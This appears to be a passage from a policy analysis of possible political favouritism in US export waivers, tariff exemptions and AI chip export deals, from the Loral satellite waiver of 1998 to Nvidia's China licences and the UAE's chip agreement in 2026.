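By then China had agreed to pay Loral $200 million for the Chinasat-8 satellite, and Loral needed a waiver to export it. Loral's chairman, Bernard L. Schwartz (not the law professor Bernard Schwartz who studied television licences in the 1950s), was the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in the 1996 election. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Was Warned Against China Launch* put his gifts for that election cycle at more than $600,000, though later reports put them at about $1.5 million.

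In May 1998 the White House gave Congress about 400 pages on the decision. The State Department had recommended the waiver, and the Defense Department and the government's arms control agency had agreed. On 12 February the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, passed the recommendation to Clinton and warned him that prosecutors believed "a jury would not convict" Loral of helping China if jurors knew that the president had since approved another Loral launch there. Berger judged that the benefits outweighed this risk.

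The next day a Loral vice-president wrote to Berger that the company would lose the contract unless it had a decision within a day or so. The vice-president added that Schwartz had meant to raise the matter with Berger at a state dinner for Tony Blair but "missed you in the crowd". CBS News' *Papers* reports that White House counsel Charles Ruff wrote a memo the same day arguing that the Justice Department's leaders could have opposed the waiver and had chosen not to. Clinton signed the waiver on 18 February.

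After the scandals of the 1950s, a television applicant could have lost the channel for making a private appeal like Loral's. No such rule covered waivers, and a donor invited to the White House had a better chance of making an appeal than most exporters. But Berger had made his recommendation the day before the letter, and three agencies supported it. There was also a fair argument against refusing. According to a White House aide's notes, the State Department's chief licensing officer thought that Loral's conduct was criminal but that the deal was hard to stop without an indictment.

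Loral's rivals also received approvals. By a count of Kan's list, Clinton approved 11 projects, of which Lockheed Martin and its predecessor Martin Marietta built four, Loral three and Hughes two. Bush, a Republican, had approved the Loral satellite that later crashed. But the list leaves out requests that failed, so we cannot tell from it whether Loral had a better chance of approval than other companies.

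### What the investigators found

Charles LaBella ran the Justice Department's campaign finance task force until mid-1998. *Investor's Business Daily editorial suggested Dem contributor improperly influenced Pres. Clinton* (2007), an article by the liberal watchdog Media Matters, reprints news reports on his findings. His prosecutors found "not a scintilla of evidence" that Schwartz had corruptly influenced Clinton. LaBella wrote in August 1998 that the case "likely did not merit any investigation". He still wanted an independent counsel to close the case, so that nobody could accuse the president's own Justice Department of a political motive. Attorney General Janet Reno refused.

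This is the best evidence about a link between the gifts and the waiver, but it is incomplete. Senior officials had ordered an inquiry into Schwartz and excluded Clinton from it, which LaBella criticised as a double standard. The exclusion made it hard for prosecutors to learn why Clinton granted the waiver.

The department also kept LaBella's memorandum secret for almost two years. Senator Arlen Specter asked for it a week after its date and got no reply, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Charles La Bella Memorandum* (2001). LaBella told the senators that prosecutors would write less frankly if they expected the public to read their analysis. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but here the secrecy hurt the man the prosecutors had cleared. In May 2000 Specter, who had not seen the addendum with LaBella's conclusion, publicly suggested that the Loral case still deserved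 a criminal inquiry. The full documents came out a month later.

The House had meanwhile voted 409 to 10 to create a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved their report unanimously. They concluded that Loral and Hughes had "deliberately acted without the legally required license". The House's leaders had set up the committee amid charges that donations had bought approvals, but it concentrated on technology lost to China and, according to Kan, apparently did not focus on Chinese political donations. Its report therefore covers the companies' conduct in detail but contains little about Clinton's motives.

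Chinese money also drew suspicion. Johnny Chung, a Democratic fundraiser, told investigators that a Chinese aerospace executive had given him $300,000 for Clinton's re-election, though most of it never reached the party. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in May 1999 that China had a covert plan to influence American policy through campaign contributions. The committee presented this separately from its findings on missile technology because it had no evidence connecting the two.

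Schwartz kept giving to Democrats, and the Washington Times (2000) counted $734,500 in gifts for the 2000 campaign. But Loral needed State Department approval as well as the waiver for Chinasat-8, and the department delayed its approval. It reportedly returned the application without action in January 2001. If Schwartz was paying for approvals, he got little in return after 1998, though by then a favour to Loral would have caused an uproar. The trade paper Space News accused the State Department of delaying the satellite to punish Loral for an unproven offence. The White House had earlier faced the opposite charge, that it had rewarded a donor. When it released its papers in May 1998, officials told reporters that the papers showed a routine process unconnected with donations. But the "national interest" standard was so broad that outsiders had little way to check this.

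In January 2002 Loral settled with the State Department for $20 million without admitting or denying the charges. It agreed to pay a $14 million fine over seven years and to spend at least $6 million on better export controls. The U.S. Customs Service's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002) called the $20 million the largest fine an American company had paid under the arms export law. That was a tenth of the price of Chinasat-8. The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes at about the same time. In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled 123 charges for $32 million, according to SpaceNews (2003).

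George W. Bush was president by then, so the decision not to prosecute Loral was hardly a Democratic favour to a donor. But the 1998 waiver may have weakened the case, as the prosecutors had feared.

### The 1998 law and its cost

Congress had changed the rules long before these settlements. Clinton signed *Public Law 105-261*, a defence act, in October 1998, although he "strongly opposed" its satellite provisions. From 15 March 1999 the act moved commercial satellites back to the State Department's Munitions List, which covers weapons. Companies now needed a separate licence to review a failed launch, and intelligence agencies had to examine applications. With each waiver, the president had to send Congress a detailed justification covering 13 security and economic questions.

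The act also urged presidents not to issue a blanket waiver. In March 1998 a White House official had proposed one for all future launches in return for China's cooperation on missile exports. A blanket waiver would have ended the president's power to favour one satellite maker over another, but it would also have given up the leverage of refusing individual requests and Congress's chance to object to a particular satellite. Congress kept the case-by-case decisions and required the president to explain them.

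When Kan updated the chronology in October 2003, Clinton's 1998 waiver was still the most recent, and China had launched no commercial satellites since 1999. The new law was one cause, and another was the new missile sanctions that the State Department imposed in September 2001. Those sanctions barred satellite exports to China regardless of the licensing rules.

The Munitions List covered satellite exports to every country, so a law aimed at China also burdened sales to friendly states. Congress spared NATO members and other major allies some of the extra requirements. Satellite makers argued, as chipmakers do today, that foreign rivals would take the business. Their trade association calculated that the American share of orders for large communications satellites fell from 76% in 1997 to 45% in 2000. It also claimed that California's satellite industry had lost $1.2 billion in potential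 revenue and more than 1,000 new jobs.

Others blamed a weak market, since commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001. That drop cannot explain the earlier loss of share, because the association's figures imply that total orders rose from about 25 in 1997 to 29 in 2000, while American companies' orders fell from 19 to 13. But 1997 was a peak year for the American companies, and with so few orders, each one moved the share by about four percentage points. The law also took effect only in 1999, and European makers might have gained ground without it.

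In 2001, Congress's auditors found that State and Commerce took about equally long to process licences. This weakens the complaint about delay, though customers may have worried more about refusal. In February 1999, for example, the administration refused to let Hughes export a $450 million satellite system because the Chinese army might use it. The buyers, a consortium based in Asia, dropped Hughes within two months.

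Alcatel, a French company, later sold satellites without American parts, and China launched one of them, Apstar 6, on a Long March rocket in 2005. China got a modern satellite anyway, and an American manufacturer lost the chance to sell it.

In the defence act for 2013, Congress let the president take commercial satellites off the Munitions List, and most of them returned to Commerce Department control the following year. The law still forbids launching them in China unless the president waives the ban, case by case, in the national interest.

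## Exemptions from US tariffs, 2018 to 2020

The record of tariff exemptions is fuller than that of satellite waivers because it includes unsuccessful requests. From 2018 to 2020, American companies filed more than 150,000 requests, and the government posted most of them online with its decisions.

The Trump administration imposed two sets of tariffs in 2018. In March it put 25% on many steel imports and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. In July it began taxing Chinese goods, in response to China's treatment of foreign companies' technology. The tariffs on Chinese goods rose to as much as 25% and eventually covered imports worth about $370 billion a year. Companies that depended on these imports could ask for an exemption. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that also runs the export controls used against Anthropic's models in 2026, handled requests for steel and aluminium. The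 Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade deals for the president, handled requests for Chinese goods.

### How a company applied

For Chinese goods, a company filed a separate request for each product, with a description, a ten-digit customs code, sales figures and an argument for the exemption. Anyone could comment within 14 days, and the applicant then had seven days to reply. USTR published five criteria, which GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021) sets out (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress):

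1. whether the product was available only from China
2. whether the tariff would cause "severe economic harm" to the applicant or other American interests
3. whether the product mattered to Chinese industrial programmes such as "Made in China 2025", a plan to lead the world in advanced manufacturing
4. whether an exemption would undermine the purpose of the tariffs
5. whether customs officers could recognise the product at the border.

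No single criterion was decisive, and USTR never defined "severe economic harm". In the later rounds, a first reviewer spent 10 to 15 minutes on each request and a second reviewer spent up to 15 more. The agency's General Counsel then sent recommendations to the Trade Representative, who never changed one, according to officials. A single memorandum recommended refusing 4,416 requests. Refused applicants got a letter giving one main reason, which in 69% of cases was failure to show severe economic harm. USTR gave no reasons for approvals.

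Companies seeking exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs filled in a form with physical details of the product, such as its dimensions, strength and chemical composition. American metal producers could object, but they had to show that they could supply the product within eight weeks. From September 2018, applicants could rebut objections, and objectors could respond. Another branch of the Commerce Department assessed contested requests, and then an official at the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided them and posted a short memorandum. According to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020), BIS mostly refused requests that contained technical errors or had drawn an objection. It missed its own deadlines for about three quarters of its decisions, and 841 took more than a year.

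| | Chinese goods | Steel and aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | USTR | BIS |
| Requests | About 53,000 | About 106,000 by November 2019 |
| Main question | Would the tariff cause severe harm, and is China the only source? | Can an American producer supply the product within eight weeks? |
| Share approved | 13% | About two thirds |
| Who could use an exemption | Any importer of the product | Only the applicant, up to a set quantity |

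Steel exemptions were better suited to patronage than exemptions for Chinese products because each went to a single company. An official who exempted a Chinese product to help a friend would also have exempted it for the friend's competitors.

### Donations and approvals

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether exemption decisions on Chinese goods were related to companies' political spending. Their sample was 7,015 requests from publicly traded companies with complete data. USTR approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%.

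American companies may not give money directly to federal candidates, but they can sponsor political action committees (PACs), which collect donations from managers and other staff and pass them on. The researchers took PAC donations from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, and lobbying expenses from a data set compiled by another finance scholar. They used figures for the 2016 election, at least two years before the tariffs, so companies probably did not give the money to obtain exemptions. If the money helped them, officials were more likely rewarding past support.

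The raw averages suggest a pattern. For every $1 million of assets, the companies behind approved requests had given $3.80 to Republicans and $0.31 to Democrats. For refused requests the figures were $1.70 and $0.57. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as what they imported. To allow for this, the researchers used a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic is associated with approval when the others are held constant. In simplified form, theirs was:

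*P*(approval) = Φ(*a* + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*L* + other characteristics)

Here *R* and *D* are donations to Republicans and Democrats, and *L* is lobbying expenses, all relative to the company's assets. Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other characteristics include the company's size, profits, industry and type of product. If politics made no difference, *b*₁ and *b*₂ should be close to zero. The estimate of *b*₁ was positive and that of *b*₂ was negative, and neither was likely to be due to chance.

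They also tried to control for merit. They recorded whether the applicant admitted that substitutes existed outside China, whether the product was on a newspaper's list of "Made in China 2025" goods, and whether it was a finished product. The last was a stand-in for harm to American interests, since imported parts support factory jobs in the United States. With these controls in place, they estimated the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, a common yardstick for a fairly large difference between companies:

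| One-standard-deviation increase in | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying | +2.15 percentage points |

These changes are large relative to the average approval rate of 14.6%, and the sums of money were small. For a company with $7.3 billion in assets, a typical size in the sample, one standard deviation in donations was about $44,000 to Republicans or $13,000 to Democrats. Most donors gave to both parties, and on average the gain from their Republican donations outweighed the loss from their Democratic ones. The researchers estimated that political spending added 94 approvals to the 928 expected without it. This is a net figure, so the number of decisions that politics changed, in either direction, would be higher.

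### What an exemption was worth

Fotak and colleagues also found that an applicant's shares rose about half a percent more than expected in the five days around an approval, a gain of about $51 million for the median company. Multiplying across all the approvals, they estimated a total gain of about $57 billion.

That total is hard to believe. GAO estimated that exemptions had saved all importers combined about $14 billion in tariffs by the end of 2020, and most exemptions had expired by then. The companies in the study filed an average of 19 requests each, and USTR announced its decisions in batches, so the researchers probably counted the same rise in share price several times.

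A rougher estimate still shows the incentive. If importers saved $14 billion from about 6,700 successful requests, each approval was worth about $2 million on average. For a company with 19 requests, a 3.94 percentage point higher chance of approval on each comes to about three quarters of an extra approval, worth roughly $1.6 million. If the donations caused the difference, the expected gain was far larger than the $44,000 donated.

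### Other explanations

China aimed its retaliatory tariffs at Republican areas, so officials may have wanted to help companies there for economic reasons. Fotak and colleagues removed 11 states that had had two Republican senators since 2000, and the party effects remained. The effects also remained when they controlled for each company's home state, the number of jobs and exposure to political risk, and when they removed the industries that give most to Republicans. The lobbying effect was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for home state.

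Another possible explanation for why lobbying helped is that companies that spend money on politics know how to write a good application. But companies that gave to Democrats should have learned just as much, and their applications were less likely to succeed. That penalty is therefore the study's strongest evidence of favouritism.

Companies also did better if they hired lobbyists who had worked for the Trump administration or later joined it. But donors to Trump's inauguration did no better than other applicants. This is some evidence against the theory that the White House was rewarding its friends, because an inauguration gift is a more direct sign of loyalty to the president than a PAC donation to a Republican congressman.

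### What the regression cannot show

The regression shows that, among requests with similar recorded characteristics, those from Republican donors were approved more often and those from Democratic donors less often. It does not show that officials considered donations or that any particular company received a favour.

The measures of merit were also crude. USTR most often refused requests for lack of severe economic harm, which its officials judged in later rounds partly by comparing the value of the import with the company's revenue. The researchers' model did not include this comparison. If Republican donors depended more on their Chinese imports than Democratic donors in the same industry, they would have deserved more exemptions. The 7,015 requests came from only about 360 companies, so such a difference could have arisen by chance.

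One of the merit measures also appears to contain an error. The paper reports that products on the "Made in China 2025" list were 67 percentage points less likely to win approval, and that officials virtually never approved them. But its table of averages shows that 62% of approved requests were for such products, compared with 35% of refused requests. These figures cannot both be right. The party effects are about the same size without the merit controls, so they do not depend on this measure. But the paper's conclusion that strategic importance to China was the biggest factor in USTR's decisions is unreliable.

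It is also unclear how politics would have influenced the decisions. Many of the first reviewers were contractors with a few minutes for each request, and nobody has shown that they knew who had donated to whom. The General Counsel had more opportunity to take politics into account. GAO read 12 randomly chosen exemption files, and the General Counsel's comment section was blank in all of them. In one of those cases, the General Counsel had changed a recommended denial to an approval, and nobody outside the agency can check whether there was a good reason. USTR officials said the General Counsel did not have to record one.

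GAO ran its own regression, with no political data, on about 52,000 requests. It found that requests for public-health products were about 14 percentage points more likely to be approved than others. Requests in the two later rounds were about 21 percentage points less likely to be approved than those in the first two, after controlling for product type. USTR officials said this was partly because the later forms asked for more financial information. USTR also objected that the regression did not properly reflect its five criteria. GAO replied that USTR had never given specific measures for many of them.

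USTR accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to write down its procedures for granting exemptions and for extending them.

### Unrecorded meetings at Commerce

Fotak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 14,671 steel and aluminium requests from listed companies. BIS had approved almost 89% of these, and neither donations nor lobbying affected the outcome. The researchers attribute this to the process, which was more open and had oversight from an inspector general.

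That may be right, but the two systems also differed in other ways. An official deciding whether an American mill can deliver a certain grade of steel in eight weeks has less room for favours than one deciding whether harm is "severe". And when officials approve almost nine requests in ten, they can't be punishing many applicants by refusing them.

The inspector general was less impressed with BIS. In October 2019 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) warned the Commerce Secretary about three problems:

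- **Unofficial appeals.** The rules did not allow appeals, but BIS had reconsidered several approvals after an objector asked it to. The investigators found no evidence that BIS had then withdrawn or changed any of them.
- **A changed criterion.** BIS altered a rule for screening new requests within days of hearing from an objector. There was no evidence that applicants knew about the conversation or had a chance to respond. The investigators expected the change to lead BIS to reject more requests before posting them.
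- **Missing records.** The investigators examined more than 100 meetings and phone calls between officials and interested parties from March 2018 to March 2019. None had an official record of what the participants discussed.

The investigators' alert reported an "appearance" of improper influence, and they could hardly have gone further without notes of the meetings. The alert does not contradict the regression, because the researchers tested the politics of companies that requested exemptions, while the first two problems involved a company that opposed them. A steel producer that got BIS to reject more requests would have benefited without appearing in the data. Finding this kind of influence would require comparing the objectors' donations.

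A court had cancelled the decision to move a television channel to St. Louis over private approaches much like these, but the Commerce Department's inspector general could only recommend changes, such as keeping records of every discussion and creating a formal process for changing criteria. The office did not ask for a formal reply because it had already briefed the officials concerned. Its final audit, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (January 2021), was harsher and found that the decisions were based on incomplete and inaccurate information. Commerce agreed to all three of GAO's recommendations in 2020, but these concerned filing errors, delays and the effects of the tariffs, not private contacts.

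### Why favouritism could be measured

Researchers could test for favouritism here because thousands of companies had made similar requests and the agencies published refusals as well as approvals. The application forms contained facts related to the published criteria, so researchers could control for merit at least roughly. Federal law also requires PACs to report their donations, so researchers could see which party a company had supported. Almost none of this information exists for approvals of AI models, because there are few decisions and the criteria are secret.

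The same records are incomplete because companies can give through groups that hide their donors, and private conversations may go unrecorded. Fotak and colleagues argue that they probably underestimated the effect of politics because they missed some connections.

Publication also did not prevent the pattern the researchers found. The full study appeared in 2025, four years after almost all the exemptions had expired, too late to help a company that had lost one. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the researchers concluded that federal institutions "do not prevent an administration" from using exemptions to reward supporters and punish opponents. They noted that their findings cover only one administration. They were still collecting data on the relatively few exemptions the Biden administration had processed.

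### What happened to the exemptions

USTR stopped granting exemptions in 2020, apart from a few for medical products. It had granted more than 2,200 and extended 549 of them, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *USTR to weigh renewing previously extended Section 301 exclusions*. The Biden administration reinstated 352 in March 2022, and later extensions kept a smaller group in effect into 2026.

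In 2020 Commerce moved partly away from case-by-case decisions by creating general exemptions for certain metal products, so some importers no longer had to apply (GAO, *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*, 2021). Many companies had asked for more than they needed, and GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023) found that importers had used only a small proportion of the quantities BIS had approved.

Trump closed the steel and aluminium exemption system to new requests in February 2025. The Commerce Department then set up a process for American producers to request that the tariffs be extended to more products. That April, Trump issued a presidential memorandum exempting smartphones and computers from his new tariffs on most countries. This exemption had no application form or criteria, so there were no refused applications for researchers to compare.

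## AI chip exports since 2025

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models, that it now needed an export licence to sell its H20 chip to China. By August, Nvidia had agreed to give the government a share of its Chinese revenue in return for the licence. The administration also allowed chip exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose national security adviser had backed a large investment in a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons had founded.

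### From one rule to separate deals

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design nearly all the best ones. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export the most powerful chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can use to build frontier models for military and civilian purposes. Chinese companies can get around the licence requirement by buying through a middleman abroad or renting time on chips outside China, so BIS has kept widening the controls.

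In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which let some countries buy AI chips without limit, capped purchases by most, and barred China and a few others from buying any. Chipmakers and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would stop enforcing the rule and replace it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there would be no replacement. BIS did not formally remove most of the old text until 19 November 2026.

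In the meantime the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went back to its earlier licence requirement, which covered China and a few dozen other countries, and the administration negotiated separately with governments it favoured. The November 2026 rule extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS feared that buyers would pass chips on to China. It also requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H200 chips provide. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom credit others with writing their rules, so the phrase suggests that control of chip policy had moved closer to the president.

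The Diffusion Rule's caps, like the fixed limits on owning radio stations, left less room for favours than separate deals do. But the rule had faults, such as capping sales to allies like Poland and Switzerland.

### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the Biden administration's limits, so that it could sell the chip in China without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 now needed one, using the kind of "is informed" letter that it later sent to Anthropic. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived. It wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

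Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had just attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where guests reportedly paid $1 million a seat. NPR reported on 9 April that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after the dinner. That same day, the government sent Nvidia its letter restricting the chip. If Huang went to the dinner to protect the H20, he failed. Anyone who inferred a favour from the timing would have been proved wrong within a week.

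Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia said that officials had promised it licences. Lutnick tied the reversal to a trade agreement with China over rare-earth magnets, and argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The Commerce Department had still not issued any licences when Huang met Trump again on 6 August. It began issuing them two days later.

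The Financial Times then reported the terms, under which Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China and its rival AMD would pay the same share on a similar chip. Trump told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20% and that Huang had talked him down. Because the president described the bargain himself, the link between payment and approval doesn't have to be inferred from dates. The arrangement resembles McChesney's rent extraction, in which a firm pays to keep business it already had, except that the money was meant for the public treasury.

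The bargain made sense for Nvidia, which would have paid $1.2 billion on $8 billion of sales a quarter and kept the rest. However, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, so a 15 per cent share would be $7.5 million. Nvidia had told its shareholders in August that the US government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

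### Whether the government may charge for a licence

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court enforces this strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports, set at 0.125% of the cargo's value. The court held that the government may charge exporters for a service, but that the charge must roughly match their use of it, and that a cargo's value is a poor measure of harbour use. A charge of 15% of revenue is even less closely related to the cost of reviewing a licence application.

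The second objection is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application.

The administration's main defence was that the companies had agreed to pay, so it had not imposed a tax on anyone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Commerce Department was still working out the arrangement's legality and mechanics. The argument from consent has some force, since companies may lawfully give the government money and taxes are normally compulsory. But Nvidia could not legally sell the chip without official approval, which came after it agreed to pay. Courts have often refused to let officials make a benefit depend on giving up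 a constitutional right. Consent is an even weaker defence under the 2018 act, which has no exception for applicants willing to pay a fee.

No court tested these arguments, because Nvidia, which had the best right to sue, wanted the licence and would have had to sue the people who decided its applications. A taxpayer would struggle to show the personal injury needed to sue.

Critics also saw a contradiction. If the H20 endangered national security, a payment would not make it safer, and if it did not, there was no security reason to require a licence. An official could coherently reply that some risks are small enough to accept in return for money and influence over China. But this turns a security judgement into a negotiation over price, and officials can more easily adjust a price than a test result to favour a friend.

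### The H200 and the import tariff

The H200 has more than six times the H20's rated computing speed. In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications one by one and published conditions, including testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Officials kept plenty of discretion, but applicants could read what the officials were supposed to check.

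The government also changed how it was paid, replacing its share of revenue with a 25% tariff collected when the chips entered the United States. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the H200, and the chips passed through the United States on their way to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says Nvidia routed them this way so that the government could collect the tariff, although the testing condition also required some of the chips to enter the country.

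The tariff was legally safer because the Constitution allows taxes on imports and Congress has given presidents power to impose tariffs for national security. A challenger would have to argue that a tariff on goods imported only to be re-exported is effectively an export tax. No court appears to have ruled on such a challenge.

Senate Banking Committee Democrats pointed out in May 2026 that the administration had cleared the sales after Huang met Trump privately and donated to the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. He may have been doing Nvidia a favour or carrying out a policy the president had already announced. Huang had also lobbied openly for months, including with a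 serious argument about keeping Chinese customers, and this could explain the decision just as well as the donation could.

By late 2026 Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Approval had less effect than it first appeared to, because Beijing also required permits. In July Kessler told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China let in the first deliveries in August. American licences allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

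Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full price, it raised about $600 million. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Huang resigned a week earlier, said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips, but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter.

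### The Emirati chip agreement

The UAE is rich in energy and capital and wants to become a centre for AI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother, chairs G42, its leading AI company. American intelligence officials had worried for years about G42's ties to Chinese companies such as Huawei, and the Diffusion Rule would have capped Emirati chip purchases.

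During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a preliminary agreement. The UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, and would build one of the world's largest AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department licensed the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42.

The larger change came on 10 July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE into a group of trusted countries. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) lists who may now receive advanced chips there without a licence: the Emirati government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. BIS also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment company tied to Tahnoon.

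Companies not on the list may ask to join it. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser but not the Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies", and Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define the phrase. The deadline gives the two companies a reason to stay on good terms with whoever will interpret the phrase.

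The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) explained the upgrade by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for the American military campaign against Iran and its promise to match its data-centre spending at home with investment in America. The partnership dates from September 2024, under Biden. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, challenged the decision in an August letter (Senate Banking Committee Democrats, 2026). She wrote that career staff had reportedly advised against it, and that every other country in the trusted group belongs to at least one of the international agreements on controlling sensitive exports.

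### World Liberty Financial

Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, a property developer, and two of Witkoff's sons. Trump later made Witkoff his envoy to the Middle East. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, an Emirati-backed company called Aryam Investment 1 signed a deal to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.

The sale was secret until the Wall Street Journal reported it a year later. *American National Security for Sale*, by Senate Banking Committee Democrats, draws on the Journal's reporting. Tahnoon's associates controlled the buyer. Half the price was due immediately, and at least $187 million of that went to Trump family companies and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. G42's chief executive and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

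A second transaction came two weeks before the chip agreement. World Liberty issues USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer invests the dollars customers pay for the tokens and keeps the interest. At the start of May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1 to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. At 4% interest, $2 billion earns $80 million a year, and Bloomberg estimated that the Trump family would receive about $30 million of that each year for as long as Binance kept the tokens.

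Those involved who have commented deny any connection with the chips. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters in February 2026, "I don't know about it," and said his sons were handling the business. A World Liberty spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that any claim of a link was "100% false". A White House spokeswoman said there were no conflicts of interest because Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the White House counsel, David Warrington, as saying that Witkoff follows the ethics rules and takes no part in official matters that could affect his finances.

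The trust determines who manages the money, but the president can still profit from it. *Wyden, Senate Democratic Leaders Blast Trump Family Greed Following New Financial Disclosures*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, puts the family's cryptocurrency income in the first year of the term at $1.4 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Steve Witkoff Has Yet to Divest Trump-Linked Crypto Assets* (2025) found that the envoy still held a stake that September. The New York Times reported in the same week that Witkoff had argued within the government for giving the Emirates the chips, which is hard to reconcile with Warrington's account.

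### Whether one was traded for the other

No public evidence shows that the Emiratis' money secured the chip agreement. The New York Times reporters who investigated the agreement and the stablecoin deal said so, as BeInCrypto noted, but thought the overlap raised questions about conflicts of interest.

Congressional inquiries have not gone further. Democrats conducted all of them from the minority, without subpoena power, and their reports rest mostly on the same newspaper stories, so they do not independently confirm the newspapers' findings. The Senate staff report lists ten government decisions that helped the UAE after the World Liberty purchase, and claims only that they "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Because the report selected decisions that helped the UAE, the list would look much the same if the money had made no difference. One item, the end of the Diffusion Rule,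 also helped dozens of countries that had bought no part of World Liberty. In June 2026 five senior Democratic senators wrote to the Republican committee chairmen asking for hearings at which officials would explain under oath what they knew about the payments and when they knew it (Senate Banking Committee Democrats, 2026).

Some facts make a trade more plausible. Tahnoon reportedly asked American officials for chips after buying into World Liberty, and the administration reportedly overruled its own staff to help the company he chairs. Other facts support an innocent explanation. The UAE offered military help and large investments, which governments often accept in return for technology. G42 received its first licence under the May 2025 agreement only after six months. That same day, the Commerce Department approved the same number of chips for Humain, a Saudi state company. Saudi Arabia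 is an imperfect comparison, though, because its sovereign wealth fund had put $2 billion into the investment firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Good Morning America that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, "but we've got no way to know that". Proving that one deal was traded for the other would take a message or a witness linking them. Investigators would also want the staff warnings and the records of Tahnoon's meetings. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported in late November that the company and the White House were still denying any conflict.

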